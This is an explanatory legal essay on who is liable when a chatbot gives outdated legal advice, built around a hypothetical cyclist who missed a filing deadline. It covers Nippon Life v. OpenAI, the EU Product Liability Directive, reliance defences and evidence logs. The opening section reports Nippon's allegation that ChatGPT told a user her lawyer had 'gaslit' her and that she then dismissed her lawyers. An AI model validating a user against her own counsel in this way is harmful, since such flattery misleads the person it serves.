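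The main pending case about legal advice is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Chicago in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with Nippon, an insurer, and her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT agreed the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and that she dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Nippon is suing for interference with the settlement, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law. It seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

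RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case on the grounds that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. OpenAI also argues that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other claims require. Nippon replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. Kalish points out that Nippon did not invoke a 1917 Illinois statute that specifically bars corporations from practising law. The case was still pending on 9 October.

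A ruling for Nippon would help the cyclist only a little. Nippon was a third party that had to deal with many filings, while the cyclist used the chatbot herself and complains that its answer was wrong. The argument about intent would not defeat a negligence claim, which requires only carelessness. But in *Goldberg v. Merrill Lynch Credit Corp.* (2010), Florida's supreme court allowed damages for the unlicensed practice of law only where it had already ruled that the conduct was unlicensed practice, so someone would first have to obtain such a ruling about chatbots. When Nippon sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill to let users sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. The bill would help less if a chatbot gave a wrong date without claiming to be a lawyer.

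### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older ones. A claimant therefore has to find out when the chatbot was released, and whether a later update changed it so much that it counts as a new product.

The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. Injured people must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if it still controls updates and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of one needed to keep the product safe. A developer could therefore be liable for failing to fix a safety flaw in its chatbot after release.

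The directive compensates only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, with exceptions for professional use. Its recitals state that purely economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. The chatbot cost the cyclist only the money she could have recovered for the injuries the van caused. A European in her position would therefore have no claim under the directive, even though an unlearned amendment to a limitation statute may look like a missing update.

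Advice based on outdated law can also cause physical harm. If a chatbot gives a factory doctor a superseded limit for lead in workers' blood, the doctor might leave a worker exposed until they fall ill. The directive covers this kind of injury, but it is unclear whether wrong information makes the software defective. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* (2021) that a newspaper was not liable for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer would cite *Krone*, but the worker could answer that the chatbot's advice comes from running software, which is a product.

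Europeans have to rely mainly on contract law and national negligence rules to recover financial losses. The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires traders to supply consumers with the updates needed to keep a digital service in line with the contract. If a paid service promises current legal information, a missed amendment could therefore be a breach, though the directive leaves damages to national law. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

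### Whether following the answer is a defence

The best outcome for the cyclist would be for the court to let her late claim against the van's owner proceed, but Florida law lists the grounds for pausing a limitation period, and bad advice from a third party is not one of them. She would have a better argument if the van owner's insurer had run the chatbot, because courts can stop defendants from relying on a deadline that they or their insurer misrepresented.

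Wrong information from the state is usually no excuse either. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a federal judge gave a prisoner 17 days to appeal when the law allowed 14. The prisoner filed within the 17 days, but the Supreme Court held that he was too late. The deadline limited the appeals court's power to hear the case, so it was stricter than an ordinary limitation period.

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The staff told him a rule that Congress had replaced four years earlier and gave him an outdated form. He earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay him, because only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury. If a benefits agency's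 chatbot repeated the old rule, users who relied on it would presumably be unable to recover their lost benefits either.

New York applies a similar principle even to formal permits. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the city had mistakenly approved a Manhattan tower 12 storeys taller than the zoning allowed, and the state's highest court let it revoke the approval. A restaurant fined for using black bags would have little chance of escaping the fine by arguing that the city's chatbot had approved them.

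Criminal law gives more protection to people who rely on official advice. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), police had told demonstrators that they could protest across the street from a courthouse, and the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for doing so. New York's Penal Law allows a defence of mistaken belief based on an official interpretation by a body responsible for administering or enforcing the law. An employer prosecuted for taking workers' tips after consulting the city's chatbot would have to show that its reply was an official interpretation, even though the city warned against relying on it. The defence might also fail because the state, not the city, mainly regulates tips. In Germany, a person who could not have avoided a mistake about the law acts without guilt. Advice from the competent authority can support that defence, but an answer from a private chatbot would rarely be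 enough.

### What the claimant has to prove

Liability can depend on the date of the conversation. In January 2026 the cyclist still had about three months to sue, so a correct answer could have saved her claim. If she had first asked in May, the same wrong answer would have caused no loss, because the deadline would already have passed.

| What she has to prove | Useful records | Who usually has them |
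|---|---|---|
| The chatbot told her four years | The full conversation, with date and time | The cyclist and the deployer |
| It used the superseded version | The model's version, the statute text it retrieved and that text's dates | The deployer and the developer |
| Two years was the governing period | The 2023 act, its transitional clause and the crash report | Anyone can obtain them |
| She waited because of the answer | Messages, calendar entries, any contact with lawyers | The cyclist |
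| She would have won and collected the money | Medical records, witnesses, the van owner's insurance | The cyclist and the van's owner |

Moffatt could prove what Air Canada's chatbot had told him because he had kept a screenshot. Asking the chatbot again after a dispute begins provides less reliable evidence, since the deployer may have changed the model or the database, and the same model can answer differently each time. A user who deletes a conversation may lose the best evidence, because companies commonly erase deleted chats after a few weeks.

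Blame often depends on the second row of the table. If the log shows that the website's database supplied the four-year text, the website's operator failed to update it. If the database supplied the two-year text and the model still answered four, the fault lies more with the model, though the operator may have failed to test it. The deployer should therefore store the retrieved text, its validity dates, the time of retrieval and the disclaimer shown on screen. Storing only the web address is not enough, because the page may have changed since then.

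The cyclist does not have these internal logs and would need a court order to get them. Under the EU's new directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, and if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. People with purely financial losses cannot use these rules and must rely on ordinary national procedure.
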